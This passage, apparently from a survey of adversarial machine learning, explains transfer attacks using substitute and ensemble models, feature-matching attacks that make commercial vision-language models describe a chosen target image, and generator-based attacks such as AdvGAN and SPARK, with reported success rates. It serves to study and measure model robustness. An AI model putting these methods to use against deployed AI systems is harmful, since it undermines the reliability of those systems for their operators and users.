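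Their first target was a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that kept the model hidden from them. Their substitute classified only 81 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with about 95 per cent for the target. But when they ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24 per cent of the resulting images. Another substitute, which started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, but the target still misclassified 78.72 per cent of the images made with it. A substitute has to match the target's decision boundaries well enough to show how to perturb an image, and it can do that even if it misclassifies many images.

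They then attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, with a neural network or logistic regression (a linear classifier) as the substitute.

| Queries used to train the substitute | Amazon: neural network | Amazon: logistic regression | Google: neural network | Google: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
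| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

The refinements were to augment only randomly selected images in later rounds and to reverse the sign of λ occasionally. Amazon's model was itself a form of logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler substitute did so well after 800 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that both kinds of substitute also worked for other kinds of target, except decision trees.

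The attacker makes the queries only once for each substitute. Papernot and colleagues attacked 10,000 images with each one, so even 6,400 queries come to less than one per image, compared with hundreds for the best query attacks. But the perturbations were large, since a budget of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by about 77 of 255 steps. The targets were also simple models that classified small grey digits. The rates include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway, about 5 per cent for MetaMind and 8 per cent for the other two.

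#### Getting around masked gradients

A substitute can help against a target that masks its gradients, because the attacker can use the substitute's gradients instead. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.4. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 43 per cent of the time with the target's own gradients and 71 per cent with the substitute's. An attacker with full access to the target should never do worse than one without it, so the result is a clear sign of masking. Defensive distillation also failed against attacks that used a substitute's gradients.

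When they trained the classifier with a budget of 0.3 and attacked it at the same budget, both attacks succeeded on less than 2 per cent of images. This may overstate the classifier's robustness, because the attacks took only one step and a stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

### What raised transfer

Taking more steps on a substitute makes the attack stronger against that substitute, but the later steps may exploit quirks that the target does not share. Liu and colleagues compare this to overfitting, with the substitutes as the training data and the hidden target as the test. The main methods for improving transfer all try to make the attack rely on what the models have in common instead of on quirks of the substitute.

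Momentum does this across steps. At each step the attack updates a running direction g,

new g = μ × old g + gradient / (sum of the gradient's absolute values),

and moves each pixel by the sign of g. Suppose the gradient is (1, 5) at the first step and (1, −5) at the second. Without momentum, the attack raises the second value and then lowers it again. With μ = 1, the second components cancel and g becomes (1/3, 0), so the second step moves only the first value, on which both gradients agree.

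Random transformations change the image slightly before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Spectrum simulation, for example, randomly alters the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the image. Liu and colleagues compared it with momentum, using the same ensemble method for both. Swin-v2, an image classifier that was not among the substitutes, labelled 44 per cent of the images "car", as intended, when the attack used momentum, and 65 per cent when it used spectrum simulation. On ConvNeXt, another classifier, the share rose only from 52 to 58 per cent.

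An ensemble attack averages the loss over several substitutes. In the linear example, an attacker using only a second substitute, with weights (1, 5), would reach the target's boundary at a distance of 1.11. Averaging the two substitutes gives weights (3, 3). An attacker following that direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.01, almost the minimum, because the substitutes' errors largely cancel.

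#### How success grows with the number of substitutes

Most earlier ensembles contained only a few models. Liu and colleagues used up to 64 ImageNet classifiers of many designs and tested the perturbations on seven others, with a budget of 8/255 and a chosen wrong label. They found that

success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of substitutes, and α and C depend on the target model and label. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If going from one substitute to two adds 8 points, going from 32 to 64 adds another 8 but takes 32 more models. The cost of each step grows in proportion to T, so each further point is more expensive than the last.

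The formula is a fit to data, not a strict law. It cannot hold as the success rate nears 100 per cent, and for untargeted attacks Liu and colleagues saw a straight line only after lowering the budget to 2/255. The average squared errors they report imply that success rates typically lay 5 or 6 points from the fitted line. They prove that the loss approaches its best possible value at a rate of 1/T, assuming that the substitutes are independent draws from the same pool as the target. They concede that the proof does not directly explain their measurements. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found the same general trend in an attack that also queries the target, with success rising as the ensemble grew from 4 to 10 to 20 models.

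When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of large ensembles, with up to 30 classifiers, they increasingly cancelled each other out and the search stalled. The team avoided this with the common weakness attack (CWA), which looks for a point close to a low, flat part of every substitute's loss. The straight-line growth appeared only with methods that deal with conflicting gradients.

### Matching features to fool vision-language models

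A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, not from a fixed list of labels, so the attacker uses another image as her target. Such models usually begin with an encoder, a network that turns the image into a list of numbers called features, which the language model takes as input. If she alters a photograph of a dog so that its features match those of a photograph of a ship, the language model will probably describe a ship.

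The target's encoder may be secret, but many others are open. The best known is CLIP, whose training taught it to match images with their captions. With M open encoders E₁ to E_M, a source image x and a target image x′, the attack solves:

maximise (1/M) × Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x′)) subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and x + δ is a valid input.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This is again an ensemble attack, but it uses feature similarity instead of a classification loss. AttackVLM, an early attack of this type, showed that matching the features of a target image works better than matching those of a target text.

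In 2023 Dong and colleagues combined CWA with spectrum simulation and used open encoders to mislead Google's chatbot Bard. Their method does poorly against current models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded on 11 per cent of images against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

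M-Attack, from 2025, improved results a great deal by matching a random crop of the altered image to a random crop of the target image at each step. This forces the perturbation to carry the target's content in many places and at many scales. FOA-Attack, from the same year, also matches the features of small patches. It pairs the patches using optimal transport, which matches two sets so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

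Zhao and colleagues found that even when two random crops shared 60 per cent of their area, their gradients were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.1. Most current encoders cut the image into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift of the crop changes what every patch contains. To reduce this variation, M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If the crop-specific parts of these gradients are uncorrelated, averaging cuts their variance to a tenth. The attack also replaces the random crops of the target image with the almost complete image and two similar images, because a crop may leave out the object that matters. These changes and others raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 40 to 60 per cent.

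MPCAttack, also from 2026, uses more varied substitutes. It adds the encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. PRAFAttack, introduced by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, uses the same mixture. It matches features from the encoders' middle layers as well as the last, choosing the layers whose gradients agree best with the overall gradient. It starts with a coarse version of the target image, 56 by 56 pixels, and sharpens it in two stages. The middle layers matter most. Removing the procedure that selects them cut success on GPT-5.4 from 69 to 36 per cent in a test of 100 image pairs.

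Wang and colleagues ran five of these attacks on 1,000 pairs of images with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 27.9% | 52.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 71.2% | 27.6% | 32.1% | 59.1% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 43.8% | 70.2% |
| MPCAttack | 87.9% | 38.3% | 62.5% | 72.4% |
| PRAFAttack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |

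OpenAI's newer model was much harder to fool than GPT-4o, but newer models are not always harder. PRAFAttack did slightly better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6, where it reached 69.2 per cent.

The ranking partly reflects the choice of substitutes. Wang and colleagues ran each older attack with its original settings, so M-Attack-V2 had only CLIP encoders. When Zhao and colleagues gave it the two extra encoders, its success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose from 60 to 73 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for MPCAttack. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested three of the attacks on six open models, using the same three substitutes for each attack. PRAFAttack averaged 61.6 per cent, M-Attack-V2 50.5 and MPCAttack 48.5. PRAFAttack therefore also led in a test by other researchers, but the order of the other two depends on the set-up.

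Attacks that use the same substitutes can also differ in how much computation they need. In Shahgir and colleagues' test, M-Attack-V2 with ten crops per step needed about 24 times as much arithmetic per image as MPCAttack or PRAFAttack. Wang and colleagues measured a smaller gap in running time, with M-Attack-V2 taking 140 seconds per image, PRAFAttack 109 and MPCAttack 85. All three take 300 steps through several encoders, but they can need fewer if they start from the output of SPARK, a trained generator that also raised PRAFAttack's success on closed models.

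### What counts as success

A classifier's error is easy to check by seeing whether its label changed. Checking an attack on a vision-language model requires judging whether a sentence describes the target image. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacked model writes a short caption for the altered image and another for the target image. A second language model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as successful if the score is above 0.5.

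This judge is lenient by design. Its instructions are to ignore fine detail, favour captions with the same main subject and give a high score even if one caption contains extra information, provided it does not contradict the other. A partial match, such as a caption that mentions both the original dog and the injected ship, might therefore pass. But Chain of Attack, an older method in the same test, scored 0 per cent on all six commercial models, so unrelated captions rarely reach 0.5 by chance.

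Zhao and colleagues' results suggest how much these matter. Besides using the judge's score, they took keywords that people had written for each target image and counted how many the model's description matched.

| Measure of success for M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's similarity score | 60% | 97% |
| A quarter of the keywords | 69% | 99% |
| Half of the keywords | 50% | 88% |
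| All of the keywords | 20% | 48% |

The attack can usually make the model name something from the target image, but much less often everything a person would name. GPT-6.1 Sol decided both the keyword count and the judge's score, so the two measures are not fully independent. It was also one of the models under attack.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. The title of M-Attack's original paper claims a success rate of over 90 per cent against GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues measured 68.1 per cent. On GPT-6.1 Sol, Zhao and colleagues report 61 per cent for M-Attack-V2 with CLIP encoders alone. Shahgir and colleagues, using a different judge and different images, report 31.9 per cent for PRAFAttack with all five encoders, although PRAFAttack was the stronger of the two attacks in both direct comparisons. The way researchers test can evidently affect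 success rates as much as the choice of attack does.

#### How large the changes are

Nearly all the figures for vision-language models use a budget of 16/255, which lets each pixel value change by about 6 per cent of its range. This budget is a convention, and it has a large effect on the results. In Shahgir and colleagues' test, PRAFAttack's average fell from 61.6 per cent at 16/255 to 22.5 per cent at 8/255. Liu and colleagues, using 12 CLIP encoders, got GPT-4o to mention a cat that was not there in 99 per cent of images at 16/255 and 58 per cent at 8/255. For a car, the figures were 52 and 22 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report that every transfer attack they tried at 4/255 was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

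None of these attacks minimises the size of the change, and their changes are probably far larger than necessary. M-Attack-V2's perturbations averaged 0.044 in L2, which seems to be the root mean square change per value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this would be a total L2 distance of about 17, roughly 50 times the average for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because Carlini and Wagner had full access to the classifier and any wrong label counted as success, while a transfer attack has to make a hidden model produce a chosen description.

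An attacker could get closer to the smallest perturbation that fools the target by preparing versions of the image with different perturbation limits and sending each to the target, which would take a few queries. The size of the smallest perturbation that worked would still depend on the substitutes.

With a large budget, an altered image may also no longer fit the definition of an adversarial example, which requires that the right answer stay the same. Liu and colleagues say that at 16/255 and above, the original image has less and less influence, and the attack becomes a way of generating a picture of the target. If a viewer can make out a faint cat in the altered photograph, a model that mentions a cat is partly right. Their stricter measure therefore excludes images that a language model rates as badly distorted, even if the attacked model names the target. By that measure, the success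 rate at 8/255 was still above 30 per cent for most targets.

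## Neural networks that generate the perturbation directly

The transfer attacks on vision-language models take about 300 gradient steps per image, and they usually start each image from random noise without reusing what they found on earlier images. An attacker with many images can instead use an amortised attack, training a generator once and then running only one or a few forward passes for each new input.

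To train a generator G, the attacker adds its output G(x) to an image x, passes the sum through the target model or a substitute, and computes the kind of loss used in a gradient search. The attacker then backpropagates this loss through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and into the generator. The resulting gradients are used to update the generator's weights, which are used for every image, rather than the pixels of one image as in a gradient search.

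For the linear classifier f(x) = 3a + 4b − 2, a generator could be perfect. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ(a, b) = −(3a + 4b − 2) × (3, 4) / 25,

which gives (−0.6, −0.8) at the point (1, 1), as before. This is a linear function of the input, so a single layer with four weights and two constants can compute it for every input without any search.

Deep networks have no such formula. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) treats a generator as an approximation to an ideal attack, the function that returns the best perturbation for each input. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, point out that an attack network's design limits which perturbations it can produce, while a search can in principle reach any of them. But an attack network needs only one forward pass, which is fast enough for real-time attacks. Hamm and Mehra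 also found that a classifier trained to withstand gradient attacks was less robust against attack networks, so the two kinds of attack seem to find different errors.

Even a very large generator may be unable to match the ideal attack everywhere. Suppose an input is a single number and the model's answer changes outside the range from −1 to 1. The smallest perturbation is +0.99 for an input of 0.01 and −0.99 for an input of −0.01. An ordinary network's output varies continuously with its input, so somewhere between these two inputs the generator's perturbation is zero and the attack fails. Training can narrow the range of inputs where the attack fails but cannot eliminate it. A gradient search handles each input separately, so it can increase 0.01 and decrease −0.01.

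### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained one generator for each target class t. The generator g outputs the whole altered image, and training minimises the sum over all training images of

β × L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)),

where L₂ measures the difference between two lists of numbers and f gives the classifier's probabilities. The first term penalises the size of the change. The second compares the probabilities for the altered image with a desired list, r, in which t comes first and the other classes keep their order.

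Suppose the classifier gives an image of a 3 the probabilities 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the target is "7". The function r sets the value for "7" to 1.5 times the highest probability, which is 1.05, and rescales the three values to add up to 1, giving 0.54 for "7", 0.36 for "3" and 0.10 for "8". Preserving the order of the other digits should keep the change to the image small, because the classifier's output for the altered image has to remain like its output for a 3 in every other respect.

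The constant β sets how heavily training penalises the size of the perturbation. Baluja and Fischer tried three values of it with three generator designs on handwritten digits. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label, averaged over ten targets.

| Generator | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutions, then a fully connected layer | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
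| Convolutions and deconvolutions | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

As β falls, the success rate rises and the altered digits look less like the originals. At the highest β, the generator for the label "1" failed on every 0 it received.

L-BFGS tries a series of such constants for each image, but a generator uses one β for all images. The loss also has no cut-off at the decision boundary, so the two terms can balance on either side of the boundary. The generator may therefore change an easy image more than necessary and change a hard one too little to cross the boundary.

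The perturbations transferred poorly. A generator that fooled the classifier it was trained against about 80 per cent of the time fooled four others, including one of the same design, 8 to 29 per cent of the time. Baluja and Fischer improved transfer by training a generator against three classifiers at once, much as attacking ensembles of substitutes had. Success rose from 15.7 to 34.7 per cent on one of the two classifiers left out of training, and from 28.9 to 64.1 per cent on the other.

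### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which adds a second network called the discriminator. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, this is the main difference from a transformation network that outputs a perturbation. The discriminator learns to tell altered images from real ones, and the generator learns to make that difficult. The full loss is

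L = L_adv + α × L_GAN + β × L_hinge.

L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, L_GAN rewards the generator for images that the discriminator takes to be real, and

L_hinge = average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c).

The hinge term penalizes a perturbation only by the amount its size exceeds c. With c = 2, a perturbation of size 3 has a penalty of 1, while perturbations of size 1.9 and 0.1 both have a penalty of zero, so the term gives the generator no reason to shrink a perturbation that is already below c. The limit is soft, because the generator can exceed it if that lowers the other terms enough.

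Xiao and colleagues compared three losses on handwritten digits, limiting every perturbation to 0.3 in L-infinity. A loss that penalised perturbations of every size, much like that of the transformation networks, reached a success rate of 86.2 per cent. Replacing the size penalty with the hinge raised it to 91.1 per cent, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3 per cent. The first gain makes sense because the generator could use more of the allowed perturbation. Why the discriminator helped is less clear, since making images look real and fooling the classifier are different goals.

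*PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), a successor to AdvGAN, presents the hinge loss as a way to keep the changes imperceptible. Whether it does depends on c, which the attacker chooses.

Once its generator was trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 perturbations in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. On 100 ImageNet-style photographs with a perturbation budget of 0.01, it made Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label every time. Xiao and colleagues also showed people pairs of original and altered photographs and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one in 49.4 per cent of 500 trials, about what guessing would produce.

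#### When the attacker cannot see inside the target

Training the generator requires the target's gradients. An attacker who can only query the target can train a substitute on its outputs and then train the generator against the substitute. But the substitute has learned only from ordinary images, which differ from the generator's, so the generator may find errors that exist only in the substitute.

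Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated between training the two networks. After each update of the generator, they queried the target with the generator's latest images and trained the substitute on the target's answers. This removes the substitute's errors that the target does not share.

| Target | Substitute trained once | Substitute updated with the generator's images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
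| Digits, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digits, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The gain was smallest for model C, which had the same design as the substitute.

Adversarially trained models were much harder to fool. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN's generators on undefended classifiers and tested the resulting images on defended versions. The attack succeeded on 6 to 19 per cent of digits and 14 to 29 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack did worse in 14 of 15 cases, but none of the attacks was designed to overcome the defence.

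A public challenge was a better test because the attacks could use the defended digit classifier itself. The classifier's accuracy fell to 88.9 per cent under AdvGAN, 91.7 per cent under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 93.7 per cent under projected gradient descent (PGD). A generator can therefore find errors that a particular gradient search misses, even though a search has more freedom in principle.

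### One change for many inputs

In the linear example, the best L2 perturbation has the same direction for every input, and only its length varies. Under L-infinity with a fixed budget, the length is also the same, so the attacker can add (−ε, −ε) to every input with a positive score. A single perturbation that causes errors on many inputs is called universal, a term from a 2016 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

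A universal perturbation is usually larger than most inputs need. Suppose three inputs have scores of 5, 2 and 1 and, ignoring the limits on valid values, lie at distances of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 from the boundary. A single perturbation must have size 1 to bring all three to the boundary, which is 2.5 times what the second input needs and five times what the third needs. A perturbation of size 0.4 works for only two of the three. The attacker has to choose between a smaller change and a higher success rate because every input gets the same perturbation.

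An attacker can look for a universal perturbation without a generator, by running a gradient search on the loss averaged over many inputs. A generator can also learn to produce one without being designed to. Baluja and Fischer trained two designs that output only a perturbation for ImageNet photographs, and in both the perturbation depended little on the photograph. With "soccer ball" as the target, one design added nearly the same faint piece of a ball to the lower left of every image. This worked on 78.8 per cent of images, and the same design reached 79.9 per cent for "binoculars" and 85.6 per cent for "zebra". It never succeeded for "volcano", although Baluja and Fischer had chosen their training settings using that class.

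These perturbations left most of the photograph intact but heavily changed a small region, often in a corner or along an edge. Baluja and Fischer suggest that changes there disturb the classifier's other scores less, which keeps the loss low. Their other designs, which redrew the whole photograph, made a different change for each image and succeeded on 57 to 92 per cent of images. They also blurred edges across the picture because they could not reproduce fine detail.

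AnyAttack (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates perturbations for attacking vision-language models without taking the source image as an input. The perturbation therefore cannot adapt to the image it will alter, so for a given target it has to work as a universal perturbation. Leaving out the source image also means the attack needs very little computation. In a test by Shahgir and colleagues, it used 0.013 trillion arithmetic operations (TFLOPs) per image but succeeded on only 0.4 per cent of image pairs.

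### GENADA and learning from another attack

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, trained generators to attack classifiers of time series, which are lists of measurements taken one after another. The classifiers chose between two classes, so the generator's training loss was simply the classification loss for the opposite label. During training, the perturbation is

δ = ε × tanh(G(x)),

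which keeps every change below ε and still has a useful slope. For the attack itself, GENADA replaces tanh with the sign function. Every measurement then moves by exactly ε, up or down, so the attack uses the whole budget whether or not the input needs it.

An iterative version splits the budget ε evenly over T steps. Each step applies the generator to the series as altered so far and changes each measurement by ε/T. Training through all the steps would take a lot of memory, so Baronov and colleagues start with three steps and add one in each round of training.

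GENADA was tested on three datasets and three classifier designs. The table shows the fooling rate, the share of series whose predicted class changed, averaged over the nine combinations.

| Attack | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 47.5% |
| Iterative gradient sign, ten steps | 79.9% |
| GENADA, single pass | 70.8% |
| GENADA, iterative | 73.7% |

On average, a single pass through the generator did much better than a single gradient step and somewhat worse than ten steps. It beat the ten-step search in three of the nine cases. In one of those three, the ten-step search fooled only 11.3 per cent of series while one gradient step fooled 36.1 per cent, so the search had clearly gone wrong. The comparison also favours GENADA because each of its figures is the best result from several generator designs.

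Extra passes did not reliably help. The iterative version did better than the single pass in four cases and worse in five, and in one case its fooling rate was 53.0 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent for the single pass. Baronov and colleagues report that both versions took less time per series than the gradient attacks.

#### Copying a gradient search

In a third version, the attacker runs the ten-step search once on every training series and saves the perturbations. She then trains a generator to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference between its output and the saved perturbation. An optional second loss term penalises large outputs. After the search, she no longer needs the classifier's gradients, and the compute needed to train the generator does not depend on the classifier's size.

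This generator keeps tanh during the attack. The saved perturbations contain many values between −ε and ε, which the sign function could not reproduce.

The amount of training data affected how closely the generators matched the search. The best generators almost matched it on the largest dataset, which had 613 training series, while the weaker designs fell far behind on a dataset with only 50. Baronov and colleagues note that a generator that copied the search perfectly could never do better than it. An imperfect copy can, because the search does not find every error and a deviation from it may happen to help. One design did better than the search against two classifiers on the largest dataset.

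### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, amortise a smaller part of the attack. They keep the fast gradient sign step but replace the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient:

predicted gradient = A × h + b.

Here h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at one of its middle layers. A and b come from a linear regression on examples for which the attacker has computed the true gradient. In the earlier circle example, where a and b are instead the two inputs, the score a² + b² − 1 has the gradient (2a, 2b), so a linear predictor given both inputs would be exact. Ciosek and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor is also linear for an idealised network of infinite width. For real networks, they prove only that their predictor is the best linear one.

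They tested the method on language models by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. On Qwen3-4B, the exact gradient had a success rate of 12.6 per cent at 5.1 examples per second, and the predicted gradient had a success rate of 6.8 per cent at 60.5 examples per second. Despite its lower success rate, the predicted gradient produced about 4.1 successful examples per second, compared with 0.65 for the exact gradient. Part of the gain in speed comes from stopping the forward pass at the layer that provides h.

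Taking more steps helps only with exact gradients. Ten steps of PGD succeeded 35.6 per cent of the time with exact gradients but 3.9 per cent with predicted ones. The predictor learned from unaltered inputs, so its errors probably grow as the attack moves away from them. The method suits someone who needs many adversarial examples, such as for adversarial training, and doesn't mind which inputs they come from, but it is a poor choice for finding an error on one particular input. The attacker also has to fit a new predictor for each model and each kind of input.

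### SPARK

Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK to produce, in a few forward passes, perturbations like those a gradient search finds. That search takes much more compute than a single gradient step. PRAFAttack, the feature-matching attack from the previous section, uses 57.0 TFLOPs per image with three encoders.

#### The looped generator

SPARK's generator receives the source image, the target image's features from the three encoders, the current perturbation and the number of the current step. It starts from a random perturbation and refines it four times with the same network. To keep the perturbation within the budget, SPARK stores it as a list of unlimited numbers h. Each step k computes

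new h = h + G(source, target features, tanh(h), k),

and the perturbation is δ = ε × tanh(h). This is similar to the change of variable that Carlini and Wagner used to keep pixels in range. With ε = 16/255, a value of h = 0.5 stands for a change of 7.4/255. If the network adds 1 to h, the change grows to 14.5/255, and if it adds 1 again, the change grows only to 15.8/255.

The loop resembles a learned optimiser because each step improves on the result of the last. But SPARK uses no gradients during the attack, and it runs the encoders only once, to compute the target's features.

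Reusing one network for all the steps improved the results. SPARK has 9.8 million parameters and succeeded on 53.4 per cent of the test images. A version with a separate network for each step had 39.1 million parameters and succeeded on 50.8 per cent, although its loss was lower in training and validation. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that this version overfitted to the three encoders. A wider network that took a single step and used about the same amount of computation succeeded on 43.7 per cent.

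#### Training

Shahgir and colleagues paired 800 ImageNet classes and drew 50,400 pairs of source and target images from them. In training, they used PRAFAttack's loss to measure how well the perturbation matched the target's features. They computed this loss on a random crop of the altered image after each of the four steps and averaged the results. Measuring only the last step lowered the success rate by about one point. Replacing PRAFAttack's loss with MPCAttack's lowered it by 12 points, so the generator depends heavily on the quality of the attack it learns to replace.

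Training processed about 8.2 million samples, so each pair appeared about 160 times. The training took 13.1 million TFLOPs, as much computation as 230,000 runs of PRAFAttack with three encoders. An attacker who used SPARK alone would save computation only after attacking about that many images.

#### SPARK on its own

The tests covered six open vision-language models that were not used in training, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each of the three test sets had 1,000 image pairs. The first contained new images from the 800 training classes, the second contained images from the 200 other ImageNet classes, and the third came from ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs.

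| Attack | TFLOPs per image | Training classes | Other ImageNet classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.013 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| SPARK, 1 step | 0.161 | 42.2% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| SPARK, 4 steps | 0.373 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| SPARK, 6 steps | 0.515 | 54.9% | 42.8% | 20.7% |
| MPCAttack | 56.1 | 48.5% | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| PRAFAttack | 57.0 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |

On familiar classes, SPARK with four steps came within about eight points of PRAFAttack's success rate, using less than a hundredth of the computation. It also beat MPCAttack on those classes, but not on the other two test sets. When the test images came from ObjectNet instead of familiar classes, SPARK lost almost two thirds of its success rate and PRAFAttack lost less than a third. A generator learns mainly what works on images like those it trained on, whereas a gradient search depends on its encoders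 but has no training classes of its own.

AnyAttack's much lower score is hard to interpret. Its generator doesn't receive the source image, which could explain part of the gap, but the two generators also differ in other ways, including their training. The comparison also comes from SPARK's developers.

#### SPARK as a starting point

The attacker can also start a gradient attack from SPARK's perturbation instead of the usual random one. PRAFAttack succeeded on 63.4 per cent of images from the training classes after 50 steps from SPARK's perturbation, slightly more than the 61.6 per cent it reached after 300 steps from a random start. When run for 300 steps, all three attacks tested did better from SPARK's perturbation than from a random start.

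| Attack | Random start | SPARK start |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 50.5% | 65.8% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% |
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% |

Besides saving steps, SPARK improves the final result. Even after 600 steps, PRAFAttack reached 70.2 per cent from SPARK's starting point, compared with 66.8 per cent from a random one. A search that starts from random noise seems to end at worse solutions, as it did in the tests against exact minima.

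The benefit of starting PRAFAttack from SPARK's perturbations also carried over to unfamiliar images better than the perturbations themselves did. On ObjectNet, SPARK alone succeeded on a fifth of the images, but starting from its perturbations raised PRAFAttack's success rate from 43.0 to 52.0 per cent. The gradient steps can apparently correct much of the generator's error.

For three commercial models, Shahgir and colleagues combined an unchanged SPARK with a stronger version of PRAFAttack that used five encoders. The figures below are for the combined attack, not SPARK alone.

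| Model | Training classes: random start | Training classes: SPARK start | ObjectNet: random start | ObjectNet: SPARK start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% | 28.3% | 36.1% |

SPARK's gains are modest, and most of the attack's success comes from PRAFAttack. The gain was statistically significant for each model across the three test sets combined. The absolute success rates depend on which language model judges whether two captions match. On the six open models, a more lenient judge raised the five-encoder attack's success rate from 72.6 to 82.4 per cent without SPARK and from 76.2 to 85.3 per cent with it.

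With five encoders, SPARK also needs fewer images to save as much compute as its training used: about 22,000, compared with about 278,000 for three encoders. A run of 300 steps with five encoders takes 893 TFLOPs, and 100 steps from SPARK's starting point do about as well as 300 from a random one, which saves about 595 TFLOPs per image. With three encoders, replacing 300 steps with 50 saves only 47 TFLOPs per image.

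### Whether generators find the smallest change

Unlike a minimum-norm attack, none of these generators shortens its perturbation after each success. AdvGAN's loss doesn't penalise perturbations smaller than a set limit, GENADA's main versions apply the sign function, and SPARK's loss has no term for perturbation size. The transformation networks penalise every change, but with the same constant for all images.

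An attacker could try to shrink the output afterwards. This would work against a linear classifier, because a generator that has the right direction needs only the right length, which a binary search could find with a few queries. Shahgir and colleagues tested whether it works for SPARK by cutting the budget from 16/255 to 8/255. They tried halving the finished perturbation, clipping it, and clipping at every step, and compared the results with those of a SPARK trained at the smaller budget.

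| Method at 8/255 | Success on training classes |
|---|---|
| SPARK trained at 16/255, final perturbation halved | 2.6% |
| SPARK trained at 16/255, final perturbation clipped | 3.8% |
| SPARK trained at 16/255, clipped at every step | 5.3% |
| SPARK trained at 8/255 | 22.1% |
| PRAFAttack, random start | 22.5% |
| PRAFAttack, start from SPARK trained at 8/255 | 25.4% |

At full size, 53.4 per cent of the perturbations had worked, so roughly 95 per cent of the successful ones failed at half the length. Yet the retrained generator succeeded on 22.1 per cent of images, so for nearly a fifth of images there was a perturbation within 8/255, in a different direction, that halving did not find. A generator trained at one budget therefore gives only a loose upper bound on the smallest change that works, even if the attacker searches for the best length along the direction it gives.

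She could get a tighter bound by training a generator for each of several budgets and using the smallest budget that works. If each generator took as much compute to train as SPARK, training eight for budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 would take about 105 million TFLOPs, enough to run PRAFAttack on 1.8 million images. For most purposes, a gradient search at each budget would take less compute, and it could start from a generator's output where one is available. At 8/255, starting this way raised PRAFAttack's success rate by 2.9 points after 300 steps and by 1.7 points after 600.

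## Learning the steps of an attack from earlier attacks

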